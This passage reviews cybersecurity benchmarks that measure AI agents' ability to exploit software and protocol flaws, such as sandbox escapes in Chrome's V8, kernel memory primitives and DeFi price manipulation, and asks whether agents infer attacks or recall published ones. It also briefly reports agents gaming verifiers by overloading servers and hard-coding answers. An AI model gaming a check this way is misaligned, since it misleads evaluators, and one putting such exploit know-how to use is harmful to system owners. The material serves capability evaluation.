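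Suppose, for illustration, that with only a command line, an agent relying on inference succeeds 10 per cent of the time and one relying on retrieval 5 per cent. If basic operations quadruple both rates, to 40 and 20 per cent, a success still favours inference by 2 to 1, but a failure becomes more informative. With the command line, the likelihood ratio for a failure is 90/95, or about 0.95, which is very weak evidence against inference. With basic operations, it is 60/80, or 0.75, which is noticeably stronger evidence. If a ready-made exploit helped both kinds of agent succeed equally often, the ratios for success and failure would both be 1, and neither result would help tell the agents apart.

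A bare command line, the least helpful set of tools, does not prevent recall either. Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, using only a command line and standard security software. The model succeeded in two of five trials. Anthropic reports that it recognised the web application, instantly recalled the published flaw that the real attackers had used, and reproduced an existing exploit for it.

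The same experiment shows how quickly the right level can change. Without Incalmo's tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had given up on this network without finding its targets. Sonnet 4.5 still could not make meaningful progress without them on five of the nine networks in Anthropic's test. As models get better at routine commands, a command line should hinder them less, and the advantage of special functions measured on older models may shrink.

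How to interpret a result depends partly on whether any single tool can cause the forbidden effect. In CritBench, one write operation can open a breaker, so an agent may only need to find the right value. In the double-spending example, each operation is harmless by itself, and the attack comes from combining them. Success there requires the idea of combining them, which the agent may have got from something it read.

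## Changing how much agents are told about the attack

An agent can get the idea for an attack from the protocol, from its training data or from the tester. To study the tester's contribution, testers vary how much they tell the agent about the attack. In the double-spending example, testers giving the most information would name the attack and list its steps. With less information, they would explain that two parts of the payment system keep separate records, and leave the agent to work out how to exploit this. With the least, they would give the agent only the goal of spending more than it deposited.

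Several security benchmarks vary how much the agent is told. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* covers 40 flaws for which companies paid rewards. When the task is to find a flaw, the agent gets no hint, the general class of weakness, or the class plus a title. ZeroDayBench has five levels of information, according to *CWE-bench* (2026). *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lets testers separately include or withhold an input that triggers the flaw, a description of the flaw and the official fix.

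More information usually helps agents. Menders, who worked on BountyBench, reports that agents did better the more they knew. But an agent that is told about a flaw may still fail to exploit it. Wang and colleagues normally supply both the triggering input and a description of the flaw, yet the best of their seven models built working exploits for only 157 of 898 flaws.

Describing a flaw to agents can change why they fail without much changing how often they succeed, as in an early result from CVE-Bench, a set of 40 serious flaws in web applications. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best agents scored 8.0 and 10.0 per cent on two measures of success without a description, and 7.0 and 12.5 per cent with one. On 40 tasks, the difference between 10.0 and 12.5 per cent is a single task. But *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* attributes 67.5 to 80 per cent of failures without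 a description to insufficient exploration, compared with 37.5 to 55 per cent with one. The description seems to have got agents past the search, after which most failed for other reasons.

### ProtoArena's three information levels

Miao and colleagues applied information levels to protocols in ProtoArena, published in October 2026. Its 80 environments are small running systems whose parts communicate over a network. They cover 11 domains, the largest of which are DNS, which translates website names into network addresses (22 environments); TLS and its certificates, which secure web connections (16); and transport protocols (11). The others include email, web servers and single sign-on, which lets people use one login for several services.

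In every environment, the harmful effect must come from an interaction between participants, as in the example of the firm's two offices. Miao and colleagues took most of the flaws from published research, rebuilt the conditions for each attack, and had security experts confirm with working exploits that it was possible.

The agent never sees the target's source code. It can send messages, study the replies and write programs, and in some tasks it may run a participant of its own. To succeed, it must submit a program that causes the specified effect within the budget. The three levels differ in what the agent knows at the start:

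- **Guided:** the description names the attack, explains how it works and gives the steps. It may also come with some of the attacker's software.
- **Mechanism:** the description explains the protocol, the weakness and how the components are connected, but gives no steps.
- **Effect only:** the description gives the access points, the permitted actions, the budget and the effect to achieve. It doesn't name the protocol or explain the weakness or the layout.

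Only the information given to the agent changes between levels, so a difference in scores should come from that information or from chance. However, the effect-only level withholds the protocol's name, the weakness and the layout together. An agent that fails at this level may have been unable to find the weakness, or may never have worked out what system it was dealing with. ExploitGym avoids this problem by using separate switches, although they control different information.

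### How ProtoArena decides that a run succeeded

ProtoArena's verifier combines fixed rules with review by language models. A program first checks whether the measured effect reached the task's threshold. Other rules reject runs for reasons such as exceeding the permitted number of attempts or never interacting with real protocol software. Two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, then read the traffic records and logs of the remaining runs to judge whether the effect was real.

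The models review only runs that have passed the earlier checks, so they can overturn a success but can't turn a failed run into one. The traffic and log evidence comes from monitors that the agent can't alter. Both models' verdicts agreed with those of human experts on the cases the experts verified.

Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the five models tested, so it judged its own runs. This gave it no obvious advantage, since it came last or joint last at every level.

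A more serious difficulty for measuring inference is that the reviewers look for evidence of the task's intended mechanism as well as its effect. This is a sensible precaution against crude shortcuts, like those of the agents that Hamin and Edelman caught overloading web servers. But it means that a success at the effect-only level is normally a rediscovery of the published attack, which looks the same as a recalled one. An agent that reached the same effect by an unpublished route would give much better evidence of inference, but the verifier might reject it. Miao and colleagues don't report whether this ever happened.

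### Scores at the three levels

Miao and colleagues ran all five models with the same scaffold, OpenHands. They repeated runs spoiled by tool errors, broken environments or missing evidence. They kept one result for each combination of model, environment and level, which gave 1,200 results. The table gives the pass rates, with the number of successes in brackets.

| Model | Guided | Mechanism | Effect only |
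|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% (39) | 35.0% (28) | 12.5% (10) |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% (30) | 25.0% (20) | 8.8% (7) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% (28) | 23.8% (19) | 11.3% (9) |
| GLM-5.3 | 32.5% (26) | 23.8% (19) | 11.3% (9) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26.3% (21) | 21.3% (17) | 8.8% (7) |
| All five | 36.0% (144) | 25.8% (103) | 10.5% (42) |

Every model did worse each time it was told less, and lost more successes between the mechanism and effect-only levels than between the guided and mechanism levels. So knowing what kind of system they faced and what was wrong with it helped these agents more than having the steps written out.

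Even when given the steps, the best model failed in more than half of the environments. Trouble carrying out the attack must also have caused some failures at the other levels, so the effect-only scores probably understate how often agents identified the right attack.

The models were 22.5 points apart at the guided level and less than 4 points apart at the effect-only level. Menders describes the same pattern in BountyBench, where agents differed more when they had more information.

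To see how uncertain the effect-only scores are, treat the 80 environments as a random sample of similar tasks. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a proportion, and it works reasonably well when successes are rare. With *n* runs and a pass rate of *p*, the 95 per cent interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

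Claude succeeded in 10 of 80 runs, which gives an interval of 6.9 to 21.5 per cent for its success rate. Kimi and Qwen each succeeded in 7 of 80, which gives an interval of 4.3 to 17.0 per cent. These intervals overlap too much to settle the ranking at this level.

Because all the models faced the same environments, two models can be compared on only those where their results differed, but this doesn't support the ranking either. The best case for Claude is that it solved the same seven environments as Kimi and three more. If the two models were equally good, all three differences would still favour the same model a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way.

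The fall in Claude's score from 39 to 10 is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if the 10 environments it solved at the effect-only level were all ones it had failed with full guidance, a 39-to-10 split would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

Results for small groups of tasks are erratic. Qwen3.8-Max solved none of the six tasks on content delivery networks when it had the steps, and two when it had only the mechanism. GLM-5.3 solved 6 of 16 traffic-amplification tasks with the steps, 8 with the mechanism and none with the effect alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved two of the four single sign-on tasks at the guided level, one at the mechanism level and two at the effect-only level. Detailed steps could conceivably hurt an agent that follows them too rigidly, but chance is the simpler explanation because each figure comes from one run per task.

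The effect-only successes are also concentrated in a few places. Single sign-on accounts for 4 of the 80 environments but 10 of the 42 successes. The models succeeded in half of their attempts there, compared with about 8 per cent elsewhere. In the transport domain, each of the five models solved exactly one environment. If it was the same one every time, we learn little more from those five successes than from a single success about how agents handle unfamiliar protocols.

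None of the five models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so these scores don't show the most that AI could do at the time.

### Whether agents inferred the remaining attacks

The effect-only score may overstate how often agents infer the protocol, because the attack may still be in the training data even though the tester has taken it out of the description. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out earlier exposure to related material, and that the scores alone don't establish how consistently agents infer the mechanism from what they observe.

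An agent that inferred nothing could have produced Claude's results. Suppose an agent could succeed at the effect-only level only by recognising the published attack from its effect, and then did as well as if the tester had explained the attack. Claude succeeded in 48.8 per cent of environments when given a full explanation including the steps, so it would need to recognise the attack about 26 per cent of the time to score 12.5 per cent at the effect-only level. If its memory of the attack were only as useful as the mechanism-level description, it would need to recognise the attack about 36 per cent of the time. Neither figure seems implausible for attacks described in public research papers. An agent that remembered nothing but worked out the mechanism equally often would get the same score.

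An effect-only description can prompt an agent to recall a known attack. The effect itself may be distinctive. For example, DNSBomb is a published attack that makes DNS servers release their traffic in concentrated bursts, so asking for such bursts nearly identifies it. The list of permitted actions may also suggest the attacker's role. An agent can also identify the protocol by probing it, then try the attacks it remembers for that protocol. This involves some real investigation, but the agent still succeeds by template retrieval.

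The results by category only partly fit this account. On traffic-amplification tasks like DNSBomb, the five models' combined success rate fell from 32.5 per cent at the mechanism level to 3.8 per cent at the effect-only level. Agents should have done much better without the explanation if a distinctive effect were enough to prompt recall. On tasks that involved forging messages or getting around authentication, the rate fell only from 23.8 to 14.3 per cent. The agents had shown that they could carry out many of the amplification attacks, so without the explanation they mostly neither remembered the right one nor worked it out. The forgery tasks may have been easier to infer or may have had more familiar solutions.

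Miao and colleagues point out that researchers often withhold working exploit code for ethical reasons, which may have limited what the models saw in training. Withholding the code makes a copied solution less likely, but it does much less to prevent an agent from using a recipe or a general pattern, because the papers describing these attacks are public.

The size of a model's drop doesn't show whether it relies on retrieval or inference either. Removing the attack's name and mechanism provides fewer cues for retrieval and leaves more to infer, so either kind of agent could do worse. Claude lost the most, 36.3 points, but it also started highest. Its effect-only successes were 26 per cent of its guided ones, compared with 35 per cent for GLM-5.3. By that measure GLM looks less dependent on guidance, although with only ten and nine effect-only successes the difference could easily be chance.

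### Hints about a particular flaw

EVMbench instead starts with agents that know little about the flaw and adds hints. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) presented it as a test of whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI built it with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. Most of the flaws come from competitions in which human auditors searched the contracts for weaknesses.

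In the exploit tasks, agents attack contracts on a private test blockchain, and the verifier checks whether they have drained the funds. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on these tasks without hints, up from 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier.

In the hint experiment, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that one agent's exploit score rose from 65.2 to 95.7 per cent with hints. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the rise as 63 to 96 per cent, and reports that the score for repairing flaws rose from 39 to 94 per cent. The two sets of exploit figures come from different versions of the EVMbench paper. The difference between them is trivial because the exploit tasks contain only 24 flaws, each worth about four points.

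According to Cantina, a company that sells security services, a medium-detail hint about which mechanism was broken produced scores of 93.9 per cent for repair and 73.8 per cent for exploitation. Cantina names the model as GPT-5.3, whereas Peng and colleagues attribute a similar repair score of 90.2 per cent to GPT-5.2. If Cantina's figures come from the same experiment as the others, knowing the mechanism brought nearly all of the possible improvement in repair but only about a third of the improvement in exploitation, and fuller hints brought the rest.

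This difference makes sense because an agent repairing a flaw needs to know which rule is broken and how to restore it, while an agent exploiting the flaw must also find a series of transactions that profits from the broken rule. ProtoArena's agents likewise did better when given the attack's steps than when given only its mechanism.

EVMbench concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Peng and colleagues dispute this, partly because agents in their tests detected many newer flaws but exploited none. The hint experiment supports EVMbench's conclusion for repair, but supports it for exploitation only if a hint does nothing more than save the agent from searching for the flaw.

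A hint can also help an agent remember a flaw it has read about. OpenAI says that the flaws are historical and publicly documented, so a model may have read the audit report that describes one. The agent may not connect thousands of lines of code with that report until a hint points it to the right function. Its score would then rise because of recall, though it would look as if the agent had needed only a little help and reasoned out the rest. EVMbench's scores don't show whether a hint prompted recall or just shortened the search.

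OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, found that the benchmark labels at least four flaws as high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. Such errors probably affect the detection scores more than the hint experiment's exploit scores, since an agent with hints exploited almost everything in the experiment's set.

### Patterns drawn from the same incidents

A tester can also give an agent general attack patterns and let it decide which one applies. Park and Gleason tried this in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* (2026). They work for a16z crypto, part of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in cryptocurrency companies and so has a financial interest in the systems they tested.

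They collected 20 past attacks on decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which smart contracts handle lending and trading. All 20 involved price manipulation, where an attacker distorts a price that a contract relies on and profits from the error. The agent was GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. It attacked a copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time of the incident, and a run counted as a success if it made a simulated profit of more than $100. The three conditions gave very different results:

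| Condition | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Standard tools, with later blockchain records within reach | 10 |
| The agent isolated from later records | 2 |
| Isolation, plus patterns drawn from the 20 incidents | 14 |

Run-time leakage inflated the first result, because the agent had looked up the real attackers' transactions. The relevant comparison is therefore between the other two conditions. Their 95 per cent Wilson intervals are about 3 to 30 per cent and 48 to 85 per cent, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

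Park and Gleason had analysed each of the 20 incidents and turned them into categories of flaw, templates for carrying out attacks, and a procedure for auditing a contract. They tried to keep these patterns general, but the patterns covered every type of flaw in the test. They meant to test how much added knowledge could help at best. The 70 per cent success rate therefore doesn't measure how the agent would perform on incidents that weren't used to write the patterns.

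We also cannot tell which part of the package helped, because no condition tested the audit procedure alone. The procedure might have improved the agent's work even without any attack patterns.

The score of 2 out of 20 is informative about recall, however. The incidents were public, and Park and Gleason took them from a well-known online collection of past attacks. If GPT-5.4 had read about them in training, it could seldom turn that reading into a working exploit, but it usually could once it was given the patterns. Having a published attack in its training data therefore doesn't mean that an agent can use it as a template when needed.

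In every failed case, the agent still identified the flaw, but the instructions had already specified which contract to examine and that the flaw was price manipulation. Finding the exact weak point with these hints takes some understanding of the contract, but much less than finding it without them.

The failures came later. In some, the agent put together much of the attack but missed an idea that would have made it profitable. In one, it found the same general strategy as the real attacker but underestimated the profit and gave up. When Park and Gleason lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often. The target and tools hadn't changed, so some of the earlier failures reflected poor estimates of profit rather than an inability to build the exploit.

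### Patterns drawn from other incidents

In *EvoPoC*, published in May 2026, Liang, Chen and colleagues tested whether patterns from some incidents help with others. EvoPoC is a system for finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts. It gives a language model access to a structured store of knowledge extracted from audit reports and accounts of past attacks. The store has three layers, which describe how kinds of contract work, how they fail, and what actions attackers combine to exploit the failures. Liang and colleagues call these actions "exploit primitives", here meaning pieces of exploit templates.

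They began with a small comparison on one price-manipulation incident. GPT-5 made five attempts with step-by-step instructions alone and five with relevant knowledge as well:

| Stage reached | Instructions alone | With added knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Explained its cause | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Devised a strategy | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Produced a working exploit | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

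As in Park and Gleason's study, the agent without help could spot the flaw but couldn't exploit it. But all ten runs concern the same incident, and Liang and colleagues chose the added knowledge for its relevance to that incident. The comparison illustrates what patterns can do, but it doesn't show how often they have that effect.

Their larger experiment used 88 past attacks, none of which had gone into the store. They ran the system with GPT-5 and removed different layers:

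| Knowledge available | Flaws detected | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 82 | 69 |
| How contracts work and fail, without attack actions | 80 | 1 |
| Attack actions only | 17 | 11 |
| None | 16 | 0 |

Without the layer of attack actions, the system still detected nearly as many flaws but exploited only one. This goes further than Park and Gleason's result because the patterns came from other incidents. It is good evidence that exploit templates can carry over to attacks they were not written for. However, the drop may exaggerate the templates' importance. Liang and colleagues designed the system to assemble exploits from those actions, so removing the layer may have disrupted the rest of it.

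Liang and colleagues also argue that the bottom row is evidence against memorisation, because if GPT-5 had memorised these attacks, it should have reproduced some of them without the store, and it reproduced none. They add that four of the incidents became known after May 2024, which they give as GPT-5's training cutoff. The system exploited all four with the store and none without it.

The argument gives some reason to doubt that GPT-5 was copying whole solutions from memory, but the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. A1, another exploit-writing system, has no such store and used o3, an older model, yet it succeeded on 15 of 31 incidents from the same collection in Liang and colleagues' own comparison. A language model without the store can therefore exploit many of these flaws given a suitable scaffold, so the zero may reflect the limits of the stripped-down EvoPoC more than what GPT-5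 remembered.

The argument also addresses only one kind of recall. When the system succeeds with the store, it is almost by definition retrieving templates, since it looks up attack patterns and fills in the details. This includes its successes on the four later incidents, to which it could apply older patterns. The templates are just stored in a database, where researchers can inspect and remove them, instead of in the model's training.

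EVMbench's agents needed such help much less, and exploited about two-thirds of the flaws without hints. One likely reason is that the attacks were simpler. OpenAI notes that EVMbench's contracts run on a clean private blockchain and that heavily used contracts may be harder to exploit. The price-manipulation attacks often required an agent to coordinate several contracts and get the economics right. In such attacks, an agent can identify a protocol's flaw and still need a template to exploit it.

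## Scoring intermediate steps and changing the goal on each run

Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that never finds the flaw gets the same zero as one that always finds it but never exploits it, as GPT-5 without added knowledge did in the EvoPoC comparison. Scoring the intermediate steps can distinguish the two.

Two benchmarks from 2026, ExploitBench and KEX-bench, check for exploitation primitives in browsers and operating systems. Both also change the goal on each run, so an agent can't pass by repeating a fixed answer.

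### ExploitBench's 16 flags

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench (May 2026) from 41 published flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets a short description of the flaw, the source code and the official fix, but no working example. The tests leave on V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to stop a flaw from endangering the rest of the program.

The verifier checks for 16 separate effects, called flags, in five tiers:

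- reaching the faulty code (2 flags)
- triggering the flaw, for example with a crash that the repaired version doesn't suffer (3 flags)
- gaining a partial power inside the sandbox (4 flags)
- gaining a partial power outside the sandbox (5 flags)
- taking control of the program, up to running code of the agent's choice (2 flags)

An agent can submit any number of programs during a run and keeps every flag it earns, so it can develop primitives separately before trying to combine them.

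Lee and Brumley tested nine models, running each one three times per flaw. For each tier, the table shows the number of flaws on which a model earned at least one flag in any of its three runs. The last column counts only full control, meaning the agent ran code of its choice.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Power inside sandbox | Power outside sandbox | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
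| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for the intermediate steps separate the models. Eight of the nine would have scored zero on a test that counted only full control, and all nine would have looked nearly perfect on one that counted only reaching the faulty code, because the official fix shows where that code is.

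Mythos Preview was an Anthropic model that the company had not released to the public, and accounts differ on who tested it. The ExploitBench paper says Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them.

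### Finding the step where agents stop

An agent's rate of full success is the product of its success rates at each step, given that it completed the step before. For Mythos Preview, assuming that every flaw counted in one column also counts in the columns before it, this gives

41/41 × 37/41 × 35/37 × 21/35 × 18/21 = 18/41,

or about 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.86 = 0.44.

Mythos Preview, the strongest model, lost more attempts at getting out of the sandbox than at any other step. It gained a power inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and failed to get out on 14 of them. It still did much better at this step than the other models. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never got out, and GPT-5.5 got out on only two flaws. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview did not meet the boundary that stopped the others, but they are describing only the 21 flaws on which it got out, so their claim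 is true by definition.

An average over all the flags leaves out this kind of detail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts ExploitBench results as the average share of flags earned. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 flags out of 16 on its own and 9.90 when the scaffold sent it occasional reminders. But in Lee and Brumley's results, the number of flaws on which it gained full control fell from 18 to 16 with the reminders. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but an average can rise while the most serious outcome becomes rarer.

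The reminders also changed where other models stopped. They told an agent to submit its work, to finish near the end of its budget, or to continue if it had stopped early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained a power inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models stopped because of limits in their reasoning, not the budget, since failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. GPT-5.5's improvement suggests that some failures may also have occurred because the agent gave up too soon.

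### KEX-bench's single primitives

KEX-bench, which Jang and colleagues published in September 2026, asks for one primitive per task instead of grading a whole series. Its 45 tasks come from 40 published flaws in operating-system kernels, with 25 tasks on Linux and 20 on Windows. The Linux tasks ask the agent to do one of four things:

- find out where the kernel sits in memory (9 tasks)
- redirect the kernel to a chosen address (6 tasks)
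- read a monitored piece of memory (6 tasks)
- overwrite a monitored piece of memory (4 tasks)

Every Windows task asks the agent to write a given value at a given place in the kernel's memory.

Agents always received a description of the flaw and the official fix. Each also tried every task a second way, with a working example that triggers the flaw. Jang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and scaffold. The five strongest had these results, with one run per task in each setting:

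| Scaffold and model | Linux: triggered a fault, no example | Linux: solved, no example | Linux: solved, with example | Windows: solved, no example | Windows: solved, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 21 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 15 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 17 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
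| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The other six combinations each solved at most one Linux task without the example and at most three with it. Across all 11 combinations, the example raised the number of successes from 37 to 113 out of 495.

Without the example, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered a fault on more Linux tasks than Sonnet 4.6 did in Claude Code, but Sonnet 4.6 solved more than twice as many. A benchmark that counted a crash as success would have ranked GPT-5.3-Codex above Sonnet 4.6. Each task was run only once, so some of this difference may be luck.

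Recording only a fail would hide the partial progress Opus 4.6 made in one of its failures. The agent learned to trigger the flaw reliably and worked out part of how the kernel was reusing its memory. It then used the rest of its budget on an unsuitable way of reading that memory and never found the kernel's location.

The step where an agent stops can also depend on its scaffold. The table lists Sonnet 4.6 with two scaffolds, OpenCode and Claude Code, and on Linux both versions had the same tools, task descriptions and budget. On the nine tasks that asked for the kernel's location, with the example supplied, Sonnet ran 141 trial programs in OpenCode but submitted an answer on only four tasks and solved none. In Claude Code it ran 57, submitted an answer on seven tasks and solved six. Jang and colleagues think the scaffolds differed in how well they turned test results into submissions, but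 don't claim to have proved it.

### What a fresh goal rules out

If a tester seals a new number in a safe before each trial and asks a safecracker to read it out, having memorised last week's number won't help. But a safecracker who has read published instructions for opening that model of safe can still succeed.

ExploitBench runs each submitted program three times with different secrets and memory layouts, and credits a primitive only if the program demonstrates it in all three runs. KEX-bench plants new values in the monitored memory whenever the Linux test machine restarts, and picks a new location and value before each Windows task.

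According to Jang and colleagues, new targets stop agents from submitting hard-coded answers, and an exact target distinguishes real control over memory from an accidental crash. To check the Linux verifiers, they replayed two old solutions three times each after a restart, and the verifiers rejected all six attempts. The verifiers also accepted known working exploits in all 12 trials, so they were not rejecting everything.

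In an audit of 615 ExploitBench runs, Lee and Brumley found that agents had submitted 429 programs containing a hard-coded memory address, none of which earned credit for it. The audit doesn't show how many of these addresses were copied from published write-ups, since an agent could also have guessed the address or seen it earlier in the same run.

The three-round rule also rejects many exploits that are correct but unreliable. Agents in ExploitBench can resubmit, which reduces this problem, but a run's score may still understate how much the agent understands.

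### Adapting a remembered exploit

Changing the goal on each run does much less to prevent an agent from adapting an exploit it remembers. Modern browsers and operating systems already change their memory layout from run to run, so a good published exploit has to look up addresses at run time. An agent that remembers such an exploit mainly has to change the ending to produce the effect the verifier checks for.

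A side experiment by Jang and colleagues gives some idea of how hard it is to adapt a known exploit. They gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 complete published exploits for 16 Linux flaws and asked it to turn them into KEX-bench tasks with working solutions. It satisfied a verifier on 10 of them. Some of the failures came from trouble building the test environment or from choosing an awkward primitive, so an agent given a finished task might do better.

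The main results suggest the same thing. Given only an example that triggered the flaw, Opus 4.6 solved 23 of the 25 Linux tasks, despite the fresh targets. Without the example, it solved 14. If it solved those only by remembering something equally useful, it would have needed such a memory on about 61 per cent of tasks. That is a lot, but the flaws are public and many have published exploits. Jang and colleagues accept that fresh targets can't rule out memorised knowledge of a flaw, a write-up or an exploit.

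They are less cautious about one successful run, in which Sonnet 4.6 used a debugger to find one value it needed and calculated others. They argue that the exploit therefore relied on evidence from the target and didn't replay a fixed template. The run rules out word-for-word copying, but an agent filling in a remembered template would also have to look up the target's values.

ExploitBench instructed its agents to disregard anything they thought they knew about the flaw. This might discourage an agent from relying on a half-remembered account, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

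Changing the goal on each run may do little to settle whether a model has memorised an exploit, as a later result shows. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench already changed its secrets every round, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), concerns about contamination then led the company to build a similar set of 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026.

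On the newer set, Astra scored 39.0 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent when the turn limit interfered less. Memory of the older flaws might explain part of these drops, but the scores aren't directly comparable. ExploitBench gives credit for earlier steps, while the newer set counts only full control, which some of its flaws may not allow. Astra also found and exploited two unreported flaws. It could not have read about them, but it may still have used familiar techniques.

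The perfect score also removes the main advantage of partial scoring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* credits ExploitBench and ExploitGym with revealing large gaps between models that didn't show up on older benchmarks, where scores were already near the maximum. Once an agent earns every flag, ExploitBench also can't measure the limit of its ability.

### What known techniques can supply

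Partial scores show which step an agent failed at, but not how it completed the earlier steps. It could have completed any one of them using a known technique or information supplied by the capability test itself. In ExploitBench, the official fix shows the agent where the flaw is, and Lee and Brumley acknowledge that many fixes come with a test that triggers a basic effect. An agent can therefore earn some of the early flags largely by reading the material it was given.

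In the middle tiers, most models did best on flaws in the part of V8 that handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in web pages. Lee and Brumley suggest that these flaws are easier to reason about because the code is small and self-contained, and add that the route from such a flaw to a primitive is short and documented. The models may have worked out the route from the code or recalled it from the documentation, and the flags are consistent with both.

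The highest flags may not be the best evidence of inference either. Mythos Preview went on to full control on 18 of the 21 flaws where it had gained a capability outside the sandbox, and these flaws came from quite different parts of V8. One likely reason is that the last steps are similar whatever the original flaw was, so one general technique could complete many exploits.

The best evidence of inference in ExploitBench is an expert's judgment of one exploit. Mythos Preview found a nearly certain way to exploit a flaw, whereas the public exploits for it worked only some of the time. In a comment that Cheng and colleagues quote, Lee recalls privately discussing the same plan with the writer of an earlier exploit, and says they dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique. It's hard to be sure that nothing similar appeared in the training data, but this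 is much better evidence than a flag, because the verifier would have given the same flags to an adapted copy of a public exploit that worked in all three rounds.

A fresh secret doesn't even show which flaw the agent used, which is why ExploitGym adds a model's review of each successful run.

### From software to protocols

V8 and operating-system kernels are software targets, not protocols. The exploits in these benchmarks mostly take control of one program's memory, while an attack on a protocol may use several programs that all work as specified. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the same agents would attack protocols.

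The case for recording intermediate steps also applies to protocols, as PLCBench's results on industrial controllers showed, but the steps may be harder to define. Reading closed-off memory is a clear violation, so a verifier can detect it before the exploit is complete. In the double-spending example, making a deposit and spending it are both legitimate operations, so a verifier might detect no violation until the second payment goes through, even if the agent had understood the flaw from the start. Experts also broadly agree on the usual stages of a browser exploit, whereas different protocol attacks may have few stages in common.

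Changing the goal on each run would still stop an agent from replaying a recorded exchange that depends on old values. It would probably be less effective against adapted attacks on protocols than against those on software. Honest participants in a protocol handle new account numbers, keys and message identifiers all the time, so putting new values into a remembered attack takes little skill. For example, someone who has read how to spend one deposit twice can do the same with a different deposit.

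## Rewriting a task while keeping its flaw

An agent may recognise a familiar target even when the target's secrets are new. In a perturbation test, the designer changes the target's appearance, keeps its flaw, and compares the agent's scores on the two versions. If the agent succeeded by remembering surface details, such as names or the layout of the code, its score should be lower on the changed version.

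In the refund example, the designer could rename the firm, move its offices to Boston and Dublin and redesign the form, but leave the two offices reading the date differently. A customer who had copied a solution from a post about the original firm might not recognise the new version, but one who knew only that date formats vary between countries would do as well as before. The rewritten task can therefore expose copying, but is much less likely to expose someone who uses a general pattern.

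### How Evolve-CTF rewrites puzzles

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested agents this way with Evolve-CTF, a tool from Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute. The tool turns one hacking puzzle into 24 versions that look different but have the same solution.

The researchers used 16 puzzles written in Python, two from Cybench and 14 from an easier collection called Intercode. They chose puzzles that leading models could already solve, because they would learn little from rewriting one the models couldn't solve. Three puzzles require the agent to decrypt something, ten require it to change a program or work out a missing value, and three only require it to run a program.

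Evolve-CTF rewrites the code in four ways:

- Renaming gives variables, functions and classes new names, including random strings in several languages.
- Insertion adds redundant loops, conditionals, functions or comments, none of which affect the result.
- Combined insertion adds all four, with less of each to limit the code's length.
- Obfuscation uses a separate program, PyObfuscator, to rename everything, encrypt the text in the code and compress the whole file.

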